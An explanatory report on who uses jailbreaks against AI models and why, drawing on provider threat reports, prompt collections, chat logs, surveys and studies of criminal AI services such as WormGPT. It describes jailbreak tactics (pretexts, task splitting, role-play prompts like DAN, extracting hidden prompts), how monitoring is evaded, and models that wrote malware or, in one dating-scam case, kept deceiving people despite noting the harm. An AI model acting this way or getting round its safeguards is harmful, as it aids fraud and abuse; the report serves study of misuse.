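# Who uses jailbreaks on AI models, and why: the evidence

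## What is a jailbreak, and how can anyone know who uses one?

The companies that run AI models (providers) train them to refuse some requests, such as those for a nerve agent recipe or for code that steals passwords. They also build checks around the model in case the training fails. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets the model to give the forbidden help anyway. Jailbreaks began to circulate on forums such as Reddit as soon as OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Hobbyists write them, and so do researchers, who look for weaknesses so that providers can fix them.

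A researcher who finds a jailbreak has to decide how much of it to publish. Publishing the full text lets other researchers check the result and lets every provider test its own models, but it also lets anyone else copy the jailbreak. A skilled group that writes its own jailbreaks gains little from a paper, and a scammer whose requests the model never refused gains nothing, but a novice who can only paste what others have written might gain a lot. The decision therefore depends on who would copy the jailbreak, which is hard to find out.

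A single jailbreak can have serious consequences, as a case from June 2026 shows. Anthropic, the provider of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user, and did not restore Fable 5 until 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had got past the safeguards. They had the model find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic, which was defending its own product, tested weaker models and found that they could do the same. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* adds that nobody had shown the company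 a worrying jailbreak that led to harm. Anthropic described the dispute as being about what the technique could extract from the model, and barely discussed who might have used it.

Afterwards Anthropic drafted a scale for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity. It adds up four scores: how far the method takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort an attack then requires, and how easily an attacker can obtain the method. A public method gets the top score on the last measure, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Publication alone can therefore raise a method's overall rating, unless the method gives attackers nothing new, in which case that rating is zero.

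### What counts as a jailbreak

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the system's own user writes prompts to get round restrictions on what the model will produce. In a trivial example, a user asks a model trained not to write insulting verse for a rude limerick about his brother. The model refuses, so he recasts the request as a scene in a play and gets the limerick. Most jailbreaks are narrow and unlock one sort of answer. Providers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all harmful requests in a domain.

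Even this definition is open to dispute. When a researcher announced a jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek, a trade publication, that it wasn't one. The company said the researcher had coaxed the model into continuing despite its refusals, but that separate systems guard against the most dangerous uses. A true jailbreak, it said, would have to beat those systems and give real help with something like a bioweapon. The distinction is useful, but defining jailbreaks this way suits the provider, since it would exclude the limerick and probably most of what hobbyists do. It seems better to call both kinds of bypass jailbreaks and ask separately how much harm each makes possible.

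Five other things often end up in the same count.

Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model reads. A baker could put invisible text on a recipe page telling any AI model that summarises it to praise the scones. The person who asks for the summary isn't attacking the model and may never notice the text. People easily confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. The programmer Simon Willison complained that NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* had misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. The agency's 2025 edition classifies jailbreaks as "direct prompting" attacks and treats hidden instructions in outside material separately.

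Some misuse needs no jailbreak because the model doesn't refuse the request. A pupil can simply ask for an essay on the causes of the First World War and hand it in as her own. A China-based studio described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) apparently didn't need a jailbreak either. Over two weeks in April 2026, its dating apps used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented singles in conversation with at least 25,000 real people. The studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play app, which could be called a pretext (a false but innocent-sounding reason for a harmful request) and so a kind of jailbreak. But in a few exchanges Claude mentioned the harm in its written reasoning and still replied in character, which suggests that the disguise made little difference.

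An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run. Someone with the files can retrain the model to answer requests it used to refuse, and then no longer needs a jailbreak for them. There is also no provider to see the conversations or close the user's account.

Stolen access means using a model through someone else's account or API key, the password-like code that programs use to reach the model. If a programmer posts her key online by mistake, a stranger may use it to translate song lyrics at her expense. Criminals trade in such access, but buying it does not by itself make the model answer requests it would refuse from the rightful user.

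Finally, providers do not serve every country. A student who connects through a server abroad to get help with algebra breaks the provider's terms but does not jailbreak the model. The distinction matters even in alarming cases. In May 2026 Anthropic banned researchers who had used Claude from countries it does not serve to study venoms and toxins, citing its regional rule. The company's biological safeguards had allowed most of the work by design, because they target known weapons and the research had plausible medical uses.

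### What a jailbreak has to get past

Safeguards are all the measures a provider uses to prevent misuse. Providers layer them because they assume each will sometimes fail. The innermost layer is refusal training, which rewards the model for declining certain requests. To get past it, a person has to make the request look acceptable. Two common ways are giving a pretext and task splitting, which divides a harmful project into requests that each look harmless.

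The next safeguard is the classifier, a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Even if a jailbreak works on the main model, the request and the answer still have to get past the classifier. Anthropic reports that its first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% on an unguarded model to 4.4%. The drawback is false alarms, because Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. The version it trained after the Amazon report interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often than the previous one.

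A classifier can trigger a milder response than blocking. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a system that gives the model extra instructions mid-conversation when a classifier flags possible spam or malware. The user still gets an answer, though perhaps not a useful one.

Monitoring happens afterwards and on a larger scale. Software summarises individual interactions, then analyses all of an account's summaries together. This makes task splitting easier to detect, since the pieces may look harmful only when seen together. To evade monitoring, a user has to make weeks of activity look ordinary or leave no record. For this reason, Anthropic requires Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days.

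After detection, providers warn the user or, in severe cases, ban them. A banned person needs a new account, but that may not keep them out for long. One operator whose accounts Anthropic closed in May 2026 had access again within days. Providers therefore also restrict who gets access. Anthropic's *Safeguards* help pages include identity verification and a verification programme for cybersecurity work, and Mythos 5 went only to a small number of trusted partners.

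These layers do not cover every model or every subject. One researcher working on dangerous strains of bird flu had thousands of exchanges with older, weaker Claude models, because classifiers on the stronger ones block such work. The operator who came back within days ran a platform for biologists and had it send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. People may use either method instead of writing a jailbreak, and neither is a jailbreak in any useful sense.

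### Where the evidence comes from

Nobody gets to watch all of this at once. Knowledge of who uses jailbreaks comes from five kinds of source, and their gaps differ.

In threat-intelligence reports, providers and security firms describe misuse they have found and stopped. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how its investigators follow leads from detection tools, partners and public sources, identify who is behind the activity where they can, ban the accounts and use the findings to improve safeguards. These investigators can see more than any outsider. In the dating-app case, they could read the operator's instructions, count some 2.36 million messages and trace the servers. But Anthropic picked its September 2026 cases as the most notable and novel of the period, and says they "aren't typical misuse". The cases therefore show what some people do, but provide almost no evidence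 of how many do it.

A provider also sees only its own platform. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that threat activity seldom stays on one platform and may use different AI models at different stages. Even on its own platform, a provider knows only about what it detects. The biologists' platform, for instance, sent its traffic through a service that retains no data. Anthropic notes that openly stated malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated actor. Careless people are presumably easier to catch, which makes it harder to estimate how skilled attackers are.

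Providers also have an interest in looking vigilant and in promoting particular policies. The September 2026 report argues for vetting users of advanced biology features and for keeping data, and it has a long section accusing Chinese competitors of copying Claude through fake accounts. But it also includes some failures, such as the dating apps. The individual cases deserve a fair amount of trust, rather more than the general trends drawn from them.

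Anthropic's ban totals don't solve the problem of selection, because they don't show how many of the banned had tried a jailbreak. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million Anthropic had counted for the previous six months. These totals include bans for breaking any of Anthropic's terms, including the regional rule, and a single organisation can go through thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic upheld 42,000 of 398,000 appeals.

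Researchers can also study prompts that people share publicly. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared over a year on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets. The team classed 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly by users' tags, and three people who checked a sample of 400 agreed almost perfectly. Such a collection preserves each prompt's wording, date and account, so researchers can follow a prompt as it spreads and changes. It does not record who copied the prompt or what they asked with it. The team tested the prompts on its own forbidden questions, which shows what the prompts could do but not what people did with them. The collection misses private groups too, because its Discord prompts came from six servers that the team found through a public directory. Academics also have an incentive to describe jailbreaks as a growing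 threat rather than a harmless pastime, because that makes a better paper.

Logs of real conversations show what people asked. WildChat, a widely used set, holds 1,039,785 conversations with two OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). LMSYS-Chat-1M has a million conversations with 25 models, but *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes it as having less background data. The logs include failed attempts and idle experiments that people wouldn't mention in forum posts. Their main weakness is who took part. WildChat's users had to consent to sharing their logs in exchange for free access, so a fraudster has good reason to go elsewhere. The models are also old and have weaker safeguards than current ones.

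Counting people in these logs is harder than counting conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which uses a later and larger edition of WildChat, treats each scrambled internet address as a user. It first removes 3,099 addresses that looked shared, along with their 677,000 conversations, and still urges caution about results for individual users. One person can also distort a category. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) found 728 conversations about fish dying from farts, probably from one person.

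Conversations in logs also aren't labelled as jailbreaks, so researchers have to classify them. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) used software to score the language of 2.2 million conversations for toxicity, because intent is hard to measure. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user and the model scored as toxic, which gave 36,288 jailbreaks, or 1.6%. This rule counts swearing answered with a crude joke as a jailbreak, but treats a polite request for help with fraud as normal. Academics who publish and analyse logs seem to have less at stake in the results than providers do, but the results still depend heavily on their method.

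Some researchers study criminal forums, where people advertise illegal services. Shen and colleagues note that jailbreak prompts had begun to appear in underground services, and Anthropic's staff watch hacker forums for the same reason. Researchers can learn from posts what sellers offer, what they charge and what customers complain about. They cannot tell from posts alone whether a product works or whether a seller is exaggerating, as sellers do, and serious business may move to private messages. Much of this research comes from security firms, which sell protection against the threats they describe.

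Court and police records are the smallest body of evidence but in some ways the most reliable, because they can link the exact words a person typed to a name, a date and a consequence, and an opposing side has a chance to challenge them. However, they cover only people who were caught, usually after serious harm, and they appear months or years late. Fraud victims often stay silent out of embarrassment, so some kinds of misuse rarely appear in these records. Each side also quotes selectively. A prosecutor chooses the messages that show intent, and a family suing a provider chooses the ones in which the model helped. The published record can leave out whether the person had to get round a refusal first, because that may not matter to either side.

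## Who writes and shares jailbreak prompts, and what do ordinary users want?

Most accounts that post a jailbreak in public do so only once. Shen and colleagues found 803 accounts behind the jailbreak prompts in their collection, and 632 (79%) had posted just one. They concluded that amateurs do most of the sharing. That is probably right, although one person may post under several names.

The study's data run from December 2022 to December 2023, so they are now out of date. On FlowGPT, a website where people post prompts and name the model each is meant for, 90% of the jailbreaks targeted GPT-3.5, which OpenAI replaced long ago. But the study was the first large measurement, and it followed prompts and accounts long enough to show how a jailbreak spreads.

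### What people shared in 2023

The team ranked Reddit's forums by how much they discussed ChatGPT and chose three. In two, it took the posts that users had tagged as jailbreaks, and in the third, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, it treated every shared prompt as a jailbreak. It added Discord servers (chat groups that people join by invitation), three websites and two existing datasets. Jailbreaks made up 9% of the whole collection, but that share mostly reflects the team's choice to look where it expected to find them. On r/ChatGPT, the big general forum, it found 176 jailbreaks in 163,549 posts.

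The study's often-quoted 131 "jailbreak communities" are groups of similar prompts, not groups of people. The researchers counted how many characters would have to change to turn each prompt into every other, linked the similar pairs, and used software to find the clusters. About nine in ten clusters were tiny. A typical one came from two accounts, appeared in two places and lasted 42 days. The 11 largest averaged 24 accounts, seven places and 208 days.

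The earliest and most widespread family of jailbreak prompts descends from "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which tells the model to play a character with no rules. Shen and colleagues first saw it on Reddit on 8 January 2023. Variants appeared on other forums and on Discord about a month later, and the family stopped spreading after October. Shen and colleagues suggest that large families grow because their prompts work, and that the rest soon disappear. Their own tests support this only weakly. Prompts from the 11 big families got GPT-3.5 to answer 69% of forbidden questions on average, compared with 64% for a sample from the small families. Being early and easy to find may have helped prompts spread about as much as being effective.

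The team found 28 accounts that had refined and shared jailbreaks for more than 100 days, with an average of nine prompts each. These accounts were 3% of the total but wrote or passed on about 18% of the jailbreaks, if none of their prompts overlap. The most active was a Discord user who posted 36 prompts on three servers over 250 days and moved quickly from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

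Some Discord users asked others to keep their prompts off public platforms so that providers wouldn't notice them. One family of prompts that began on Discord took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. Anyone who watches only public forums will therefore see some jailbreaks months late and presumably miss others entirely.

The places where people shared jailbreaks also changed during the year. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord together carried at least 62% of the jailbreaks in any month. From September, websites such as FlowGPT carried more than 75%. Some users had begun to offer a jailbreak and a model together as a service, so people who would never have searched a forum for a prompt could now use one without reading it. People then used the forums more to advertise these services.

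JailbreakChat, another of the websites, made copying easy by letting users vote on prompts. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), anyone could upload a prompt, and it went on the site after a brief check. Users voted it up if it worked and down if it failed, and the most popular prompts appeared at the top. A newcomer didn't need to understand why a jailbreak worked, since earlier visitors had already tried it.

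A jailbreak prompt copied in the summer of 2023 could work for months, but by winter the user had to be willing to reword it. People usually cite the age of the oldest of five prompts that got answers to at least 95% of the forbidden questions from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had been online for more than 240 days. But a prompt can stay online after it has stopped working. When the team tested its prompts on successive versions of GPT-3.5, those from the big families succeeded 69% of the time on the March 2023 version, 67% on the June version and only 10% on the November version. The November model refused even to add one and one when the request was placed inside an old jailbreak, so OpenAI had probably trained it to recognise the prompts. Light rewording restored much of the lost success.

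These success rates should be compared with the rate without a jailbreak, which for GPT-3.5 was 41% of the "forbidden" questions. The team had based these questions on OpenAI's usage policy, and they included requests for legal and financial advice. For questions about political lobbying, using a jailbreak lowered the share that GPT-3.5 answered from 97% to 90%.

### Public communities since then

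The closest thing to a successor is *PrompTrend* (2025), which tracked jailbreaks across several platforms and found that 43% of them appeared first on Discord. The prompts mostly failed, with success rates of 2.8% for those from Discord, 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for GitHub, a site for sharing code. Discord prompts succeeded more often against Claude models (3.9%) than against OpenAI's (1.6%).

These figures are only loosely comparable with the 69% of March 2023, because the models, questions and scoring differ. It is believable that public jailbreaks work less often now, but the comparison doesn't show that they have nearly stopped working. Averages also understate the danger, because a person who wants an answer will look for the best prompt. In Shen and colleagues' test of the November 2023 model, prompts from the small families had an average success rate of 16%, but the best of them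 succeeded 87% of the time.

The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it. Reddit banned it without warning in December 2025 for breaking a rule about interfering with the site, the technology site PiunikaWeb (2025) reported. Jailbreakers carried on elsewhere on Reddit. *Blind Compliance* (Ackles and Whitson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a similar forum for Claude, r/ClaudeAIJailbreak, was getting 37,000 visitors a week but only 148 contributions.

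That is 250 visitors for every contribution, which is about the best public indication of how many people read jailbreaks compared with how many write them. Most visitors presumably come to find a prompt to paste. Some will be researchers, journalists or the providers' own staff, and others may be curious, so the 37,000 can't all count as jailbreak users.

One of the forum's most discussed sets of prompts comes from one person, who calls himself an independent red-team researcher (a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses). He distributes the prompts through Reddit, GitHub and his own website, and produces new versions as Anthropic releases new models. He says DAN and similar prompts did not work on Claude, which could reason about whether an answer fitted its training, so he built something more elaborate. A Reddit post advertising one version showed Claude Opus 4.6 writing malware,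 instructions for drugs and weapons, and pornography about public figures. Examples in an advertisement don't establish that the malware ran or that the instructions were correct. They also don't show how many of the forum's readers wanted any of this material other than the pornography.

The best-known hobbyist uses the name Pliny. According to an interview with him in VentureBeat, a technology news site, he started a Discord community called BASI in May 2023 so that jailbreakers could pool their methods. He has since published jailbreaks for models from most of the large providers. VentureBeat reported that one of them got OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, to produce sexually explicit song lyrics and attempt a diagnosis from an uploaded X-ray. The podcast Latent Space has also featured Pliny, along with a hacker collective called BT6.

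Some of these hobbyists also enter competitions. In HackAPrompt, a global contest with ten levels of increasingly difficult defences, players almost always had to make a model print one fixed boast. At the hacker convention DEF CON, visitors to the AI Village, a venue for AI security, attacked models in two successive years and produced more than 78,000 recorded conversations. Providers run contests too, including Anthropic, whose jailbreaking challenge led to a dispute with Pliny. Judging by the podcast's outline, the dispute was about bugs in the contest's interface and whether the data should be open.

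Competition records are plentiful and clean, but they are a poor guide to what people want, because the organiser chooses the goal. The totals also overstate the number of attacks. Creo and colleagues read a sample of the DEF CON conversations, together with chats from a site where people shared their wildest ChatGPT exchanges, and found that most of the conversations contained no jailbreak attempt. People were asking general-knowledge questions or seeing what the system could do, perhaps as a warm-up.

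### Why hobbyists do it

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) gives the fullest account of hobbyists' motives. The researchers interviewed 28 people by video in December 2022 and January 2023, in the first weeks after ChatGPT's release. They began with those who posted most about breaking language models and asked each one to suggest others. The interviews averaged nearly an hour, and the researchers asked people to share their screens and attack a model while thinking aloud. They then labelled more than 2,000 passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes.

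The group was better educated and more mixed than the word "hobbyist" suggests. Eight reported having a PhD. Some participants worked at Microsoft, Google and several universities, while others included an artist, a game designer, a student and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Nearly all were men. The researchers approached twelve people who weren't, and four agreed to talk.

Most said they did it for fun, in their own time. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one replied. Another had tried to get a fight scene between Tom Bombadil and the Marvel character Drax, and was delighted when the two sat down in the woods and discussed their feelings instead. Several described simple games with a known goal, such as getting the model to explain how to cook methamphetamine, raise the dead or turn the world into paper clips. Only the methamphetamine request would alarm a provider,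 but the players seem to have treated all three as much the same challenge.

Curiosity was just as common a motive. One man would wonder whether the model would do a certain thing, then spend an hour or two on trial and error. Some people were making art. Many also worried about where the technology was heading, and wanted to show the public, or the head of OpenAI, that the safeguards would fail against a clever opponent. These people published their jailbreaks because keeping them private would convince nobody.

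Status and work were also motives. One participant's request for a rap song in the style of the *Canterbury Tales* reached about 100,000 people on Twitter. Some participants already attacked models for a living, and others hoped to, including one who said he wanted to be hired for it. The professionals also relied on amateurs' work. Members of one company's red team, who were used to more academic methods, started again by copying what Twitter users had been doing. Amateurs continued to influence professionals in later years. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study of people who research such attacks, found that a common reason for entering the field was having watched ordinary users get round safeguards and post the results.

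People express dislike of restrictions much more openly on the forums than in the interviews. Inie and colleagues don't list it among the main motives they found, though participants did describe models as fortresses with walls and guards to get past, and one said he didn't think anyone should care if an AI says racist things. On the forums, Ackles and Whitson describe a culture that talks of freeing the model from its constraints and borrows its ideals from the people who unlocked early iPhones. They think the comparison fails because a prompt that gives a model a new character doesn't uncover a truer one underneath. That seems right about the technology, but it doesn't make the wish to free the model any less sincere.

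None of the 28 interviewees said they wanted to do harm, but as Inie and colleagues acknowledge, people are unlikely to confess crimes to an academic on a recorded call. The researchers also defined the activity partly by its lack of malice and recruited people who shared their work openly, so the sample would not have included a fraudster with a private jailbreak. The interviews are good evidence of why people publish jailbreaks, but they provide almost no evidence about the people who use them.

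One participant thought the scene consisted of perhaps a dozen active people on Twitter, trading ideas like improvising actors. Most of them were playing with something that had existed for only weeks. Someone who maintains a set of jailbreaks through several generations of Claude, on a forum with tens of thousands of weekly visitors, may have quite different reasons from these early users.

### How many ordinary users try

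Most people who try to get past a refusal have probably never visited a jailbreaking forum. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed British adults in June and July 2024. They screened a sample of 3,270 that closely matched the population by age, sex and ethnicity, and gave the full survey to 906 people who used a chatbot at least once a week. They asked whether the chatbot had ever refused a task and, if it had, whether the person had ever tried to make it answer anyway.

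Of those who answered, 231 people (28%) had tried again after a refusal, about half of them more than once. They were about two-thirds of the people who had ever met a refusal, so trying again seems to be the normal reaction. If the figures hold for the whole population, roughly one in ten British adults had done this by mid-2024.

The number is so high because the definition is broad enough to cover both pasting in a page-long DAN prompt and rephrasing a question once because the chatbot misunderstood it. Grosse and Ebert wonder whether "jailbreaking" is the right word for all this. They did not check whether the attempts worked, and they relied on people's memory and honesty. Women made up 42% of the sample but 26% of those who had tried. People who rated themselves as good with chatbots were also more likely to have tried, but in a fuller statistical model none of these traits predicted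 who had.

Records of real conversations give much lower figures. Creo and colleagues counted 1.6% as successful jailbreaks. They counted another 3.3% as failed attempts because the user was toxic but the model was not, which brings the total to about 5%.

A share of conversations and a share of people can differ this much without contradiction. Someone who has one conversation a day for a year and tries once to get round a refusal has done so in 0.3% of her conversations, but she would count as a jailbreaker in a survey. Relying on toxicity is a larger problem, because different classifiers flag different messages as toxic. *WildChat* (2024) ran two standard classifiers over its users' messages. One flagged 8.1% and the other 6.1%, but only 3.7% were flagged by both, which is about a third of the messages that either one flagged. One of the two, Detoxify, also supplied most of the scores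 behind the 5%.

WildChat's users were also more toxic than those in the other datasets the team checked, including LMSYS-Chat-1M, so we can't assume the 5% figure holds for the general public.

A narrower search gives a far smaller number. For *JailbreakHunter* (2024), an expert used a new analysis tool to search WildChat for conversations in which the model first refused and then, after several rounds, produced something harmful, and found only 503. This test is stricter than toxicity and closer to what most people mean by a jailbreak, but it misses prompts that worked the first time and users who gave up after being refused. The true share of conversations that contain a serious attempt probably lies between these figures, but nobody has measured it well.

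### Copying and improvising

Some users copied their jailbreak prompts. Some of the 503 conversations began with the same words, which suggests that people were sharing a prompt. The WildChat team also searched its logs for jailbreaks known from the internet. One of these, which tells the model to play a user of the rowdy message board 4chan, appeared 408 times from 56 users and worked about 61% of the time. That is an average of about seven uses per user, which suggests that people who found a working prompt reused it.

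But many users improvise. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) compared the tactics in real users' queries with those in three published sets of jailbreak templates, including DAN's, and found that the users' tactics were the most varied. Users changed the format or the genre, turned the request into a joke, or blamed the model for being unhelpful. A typical user query also combined more tactics than attacks generated by researchers' software. Counting only known prompts will therefore miss much of what people do.

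Creo and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that jailbreaks are no more complex than ordinary chat. They compared the two on measures such as vocabulary, readability and how far a text can be compressed, and found nearly all the differences negligible. They take this as a sign that human ingenuity is limited, and warn that academics could exceed that limit by publishing something more sophisticated. Their definition weakens the argument. If any conversation in which someone is crude counts as a jailbreak, most of the "jailbreaks" are ordinary crude conversations, which are unlikely to be complex. Shen and colleagues studied prompts that people had labelled as jailbreaks and found them about 50% longer than other prompts. Creo's measures also cover only language, so a prompt that combines several tricks in short, plain sentences would score as simple.

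WildChat also shows a more credible trend. Users' messages stayed about as toxic over the months, while the model's replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way, probably because OpenAI had updated the model.

### What they ask for

Sexual content is the most visible request. Two of the large prompt families in Shen and colleagues' collection appeared only on FlowGPT, both after May 2023, and both seem to have been made for role play. The most distinctive words in one include "explicit" and "char", short for character, and those in the other include "rpg" and "player". Such prompts can be so specialised that they stop a model from doing other tasks. GPT-3.5 would write a series of campaign emails without any jailbreak, but when the team used one of these prompts to ask for them, it declined, saying "my sole purpose is satisfying men's desires, not writing email campaigns".

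The same interest appears in other places and later years. The prompts that Ackles and Whitson examined give Claude a character who writes erotica and is in love with the user, and their creator considers the romance essential to their success. In South Korea, *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) presents 609 prompts built from conversations with a social chatbot that users had posted on a Reddit-like forum. Users tried to start sexual exchanges, tested the chatbot's limits and attempted to "tame" it. Because users chose which conversations to post, dull and deeply private ones are probably missing.

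Most of this is private fantasy, which a provider may object to only for reasons of taste or reputation. Some of it has victims, such as pornography that depicts real people without their consent, and some groups sell sexual imagery made with stolen access to AI models. A count of "sexual jailbreaks" would combine all of these.

Writers of non-sexual fiction can also have reason to use jailbreaks. One of Grosse and Ebert's respondents was writing a book with a chatbot's help and wanted a gory scene. If a model refuses to describe a murder, a novelist has an honest reason to rephrase the request, but others can use fiction as a pretext. Shen and colleagues found that jailbreaks are very close in meaning to ordinary prompts for games and stories, which makes it hard for software to tell them apart.

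Other people think the model is wrong to refuse. A second respondent wrote that the chatbot had misread the request and that "I was doing nothing wrong". Medical questions such as the X-ray in Pliny's demonstration belong here too, at least for a patient who is tired of waiting for a doctor. It is unclear how common this motive is, because Grosse and Ebert did not include it in their questionnaire. They had planned to list two motives, and added a third after people who tested the questionnaire suggested it. Of the three, 121 people chose entertainment, 129 chose exploring the chatbot's limits and 120 chose looking for particular information. More than a hundred chose at least two. People who wanted sexual content or fiction, or who thought a refusal was mistaken, had to choose one of these motives or write a comment, and only two people wrote one.

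A few users aim jailbreaks at targets other than the model's provider. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) describes people who suspect that a social media account is a bot and reply to it with a jailbreak, hoping that it will depart from its script and reveal that it is a bot. The paper presents this as peaceful resistance to automated propaganda. It works through an example scenario, so it can't show how often people do this or how often their suspicions are correct.

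In Grosse and Ebert's survey, just over half of those who had tried to get round a refusal (120 people) did so because they wanted particular information. A provider would most like to know more about this group, but the survey did not ask what information they wanted. The group could include a nurse checking a maximum dose, a teenager curious about explosives and a person in crisis, who would all have given the same answer.

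## What do criminals buy and sell?

Criminals began advertising AI models without safeguards within months of ChatGPT's release. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) traced the first advertisement to 12 April 2023, when a seller on Hack Forums offered a jailbreak prompt called CodeGPT for ten of the forum's own tokens. By October the team had found 25 advertisements for 14 services, most of them marketed for writing malicious software, phishing emails (which trick people into giving up passwords or money) or scam websites.

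To find malicious AI services, the researchers searched nine underground markets and forums for 145 terms related to language models and collected 13,353 listings. GPT-4 made a first selection, and the researchers checked its choices by hand. Only 25 listings, about one in 500, were for malicious AI services, and a single vendor had posted 11 of them.

The paper's headline figure of 212 malicious applications includes 198 free chatbots on FlowGPT and Poe, public sites where anyone can set up a chatbot on top of an existing model. The team searched these sites for suspicious names and descriptions, then asked each chatbot for malware, phishing emails and scam sites. It counted a chatbot as malicious if at least one of three attempts at a request produced something usable, which is a low bar. Of the 198 chatbots, 174 ran on GPT-3.5, which answered many forbidden questions even without a jailbreak,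 so some may have been crude role-play bots on a model with weak safeguards. The 14 paid services are better evidence of a criminal trade.

### What the first buyers got

Lin and colleagues obtained nine of the 14 services, two as free samples and seven by paying. They identified the models behind them by reading source code or watching network traffic. For three services that hid the model, they trained software to recognise models from their answers, and it was right about 87% of the time in tests. The last column of the table gives the share of requests for malicious code that produced code a computer could compile (turn into a program).

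| Service | Price in 2023 | What lay behind it | Code that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompt | 29% |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompt | 11% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak prompt | 5% |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5, apparently with a jailbreak prompt | 67% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 22% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 | 52% |
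| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | 57% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 | 65% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | An altered version of Meta's Llama 2 | 21% |

Four of the nine relied on jailbreaks. Another four used models that refused little in the first place. Three of these ran on Davinci models, older OpenAI products that the researchers class as uncensored, and WolfGPT and Evil-GPT simply passed the customer's request along. The fourth, FreedomGPT, used an open-weight model that someone had altered to answer everything. BadGPT seems to have charged $120 a month for GPT-3.5 with no jailbreak at all. (The paper is inconsistent about EscapeGPT. Its summary table lists an uncensored model, but the service's own traffic named GPT-3.5 and a jailbreak setting.)

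The Davinci services mostly did better than the jailbroken ones, which often returned no code. Price was no guide to quality.

The team also collected 182 jailbreak prompts, nearly all from the free chatbots. If a prompt was hidden, the researchers could usually recover it by asking the chatbot to repeat its instructions. The prompts used much the same vocabulary as 744 public jailbreaks. EscapeGPT, which cost $64.98 a month, used a prompt that closely resembled a free one on JailbreakChat, the site where visitors voted on prompts.

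Much of the services' output was poor. The team asked them for programs to exploit two known flaws in call-centre software and received 50. Of these, 22 compiled and none worked. A few succeeded on a training platform with deliberately simple flaws. In a test with 83 people, participants recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails, compared with 69% of ordinary ones written before GPT-3.5 existed. They were suspicious readers, who also mistook more than a third of the genuine emails for phishing. These results are for 2023 models, and a service built on a current model would presumably do much better.

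Lin and colleagues could estimate revenue for only one service, WormGPT. Its two cryptocurrency addresses received 84 payments worth $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. This is a decent income for one or two people, though the paper calls it "staggering". At most 84 customers paid through those addresses, even though WormGPT was the most notorious product on the market.

### From WormGPT to Xanthorox

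WormGPT went on sale in July 2023 for €109 a month. Rivals appeared within weeks, and EscapeGPT's seller claimed that it was cheaper and performed better than WormGPT. WormGPT's seller soon announced that the service was closing and blamed media pressure.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) quotes a similar farewell from the apparent developers of a much-reported product, which the paper doesn't name. The developers complained that journalists had exaggerated. They wrote that their product was only an unrestricted chatbot, and that anyone could do as well or better with a well-known jailbreak for ChatGPT or by downloading the same open-weight model. People leaving a business under pressure have reason to play it down, but Lin and colleagues' tests support the developers' account.

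By March 2024, only four of the nine services that Lin and colleagues tested still worked. OpenAI had retired its Davinci models that January, which shut down WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT at the same time. New names kept appearing, among them EvilAI, NanoGPT and Abrax666, and Hughes and colleagues saw developers advertise such models on most major forums until late 2024.

The old names stayed in use after the products were gone. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, analysed more than 160 forum conversations collected over seven months. According to Help Net Security's article on the study, *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, WormGPT accounted for 26% of the mentions of such products, FraudGPT 18% and DarkGPT 16%. Many of the products were wrappers, meaning that the seller added a jailbreak prompt to a mainstream model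 and resold access through a simple chat window. Some sellers offered to set up a private model for customers who lacked the hardware.

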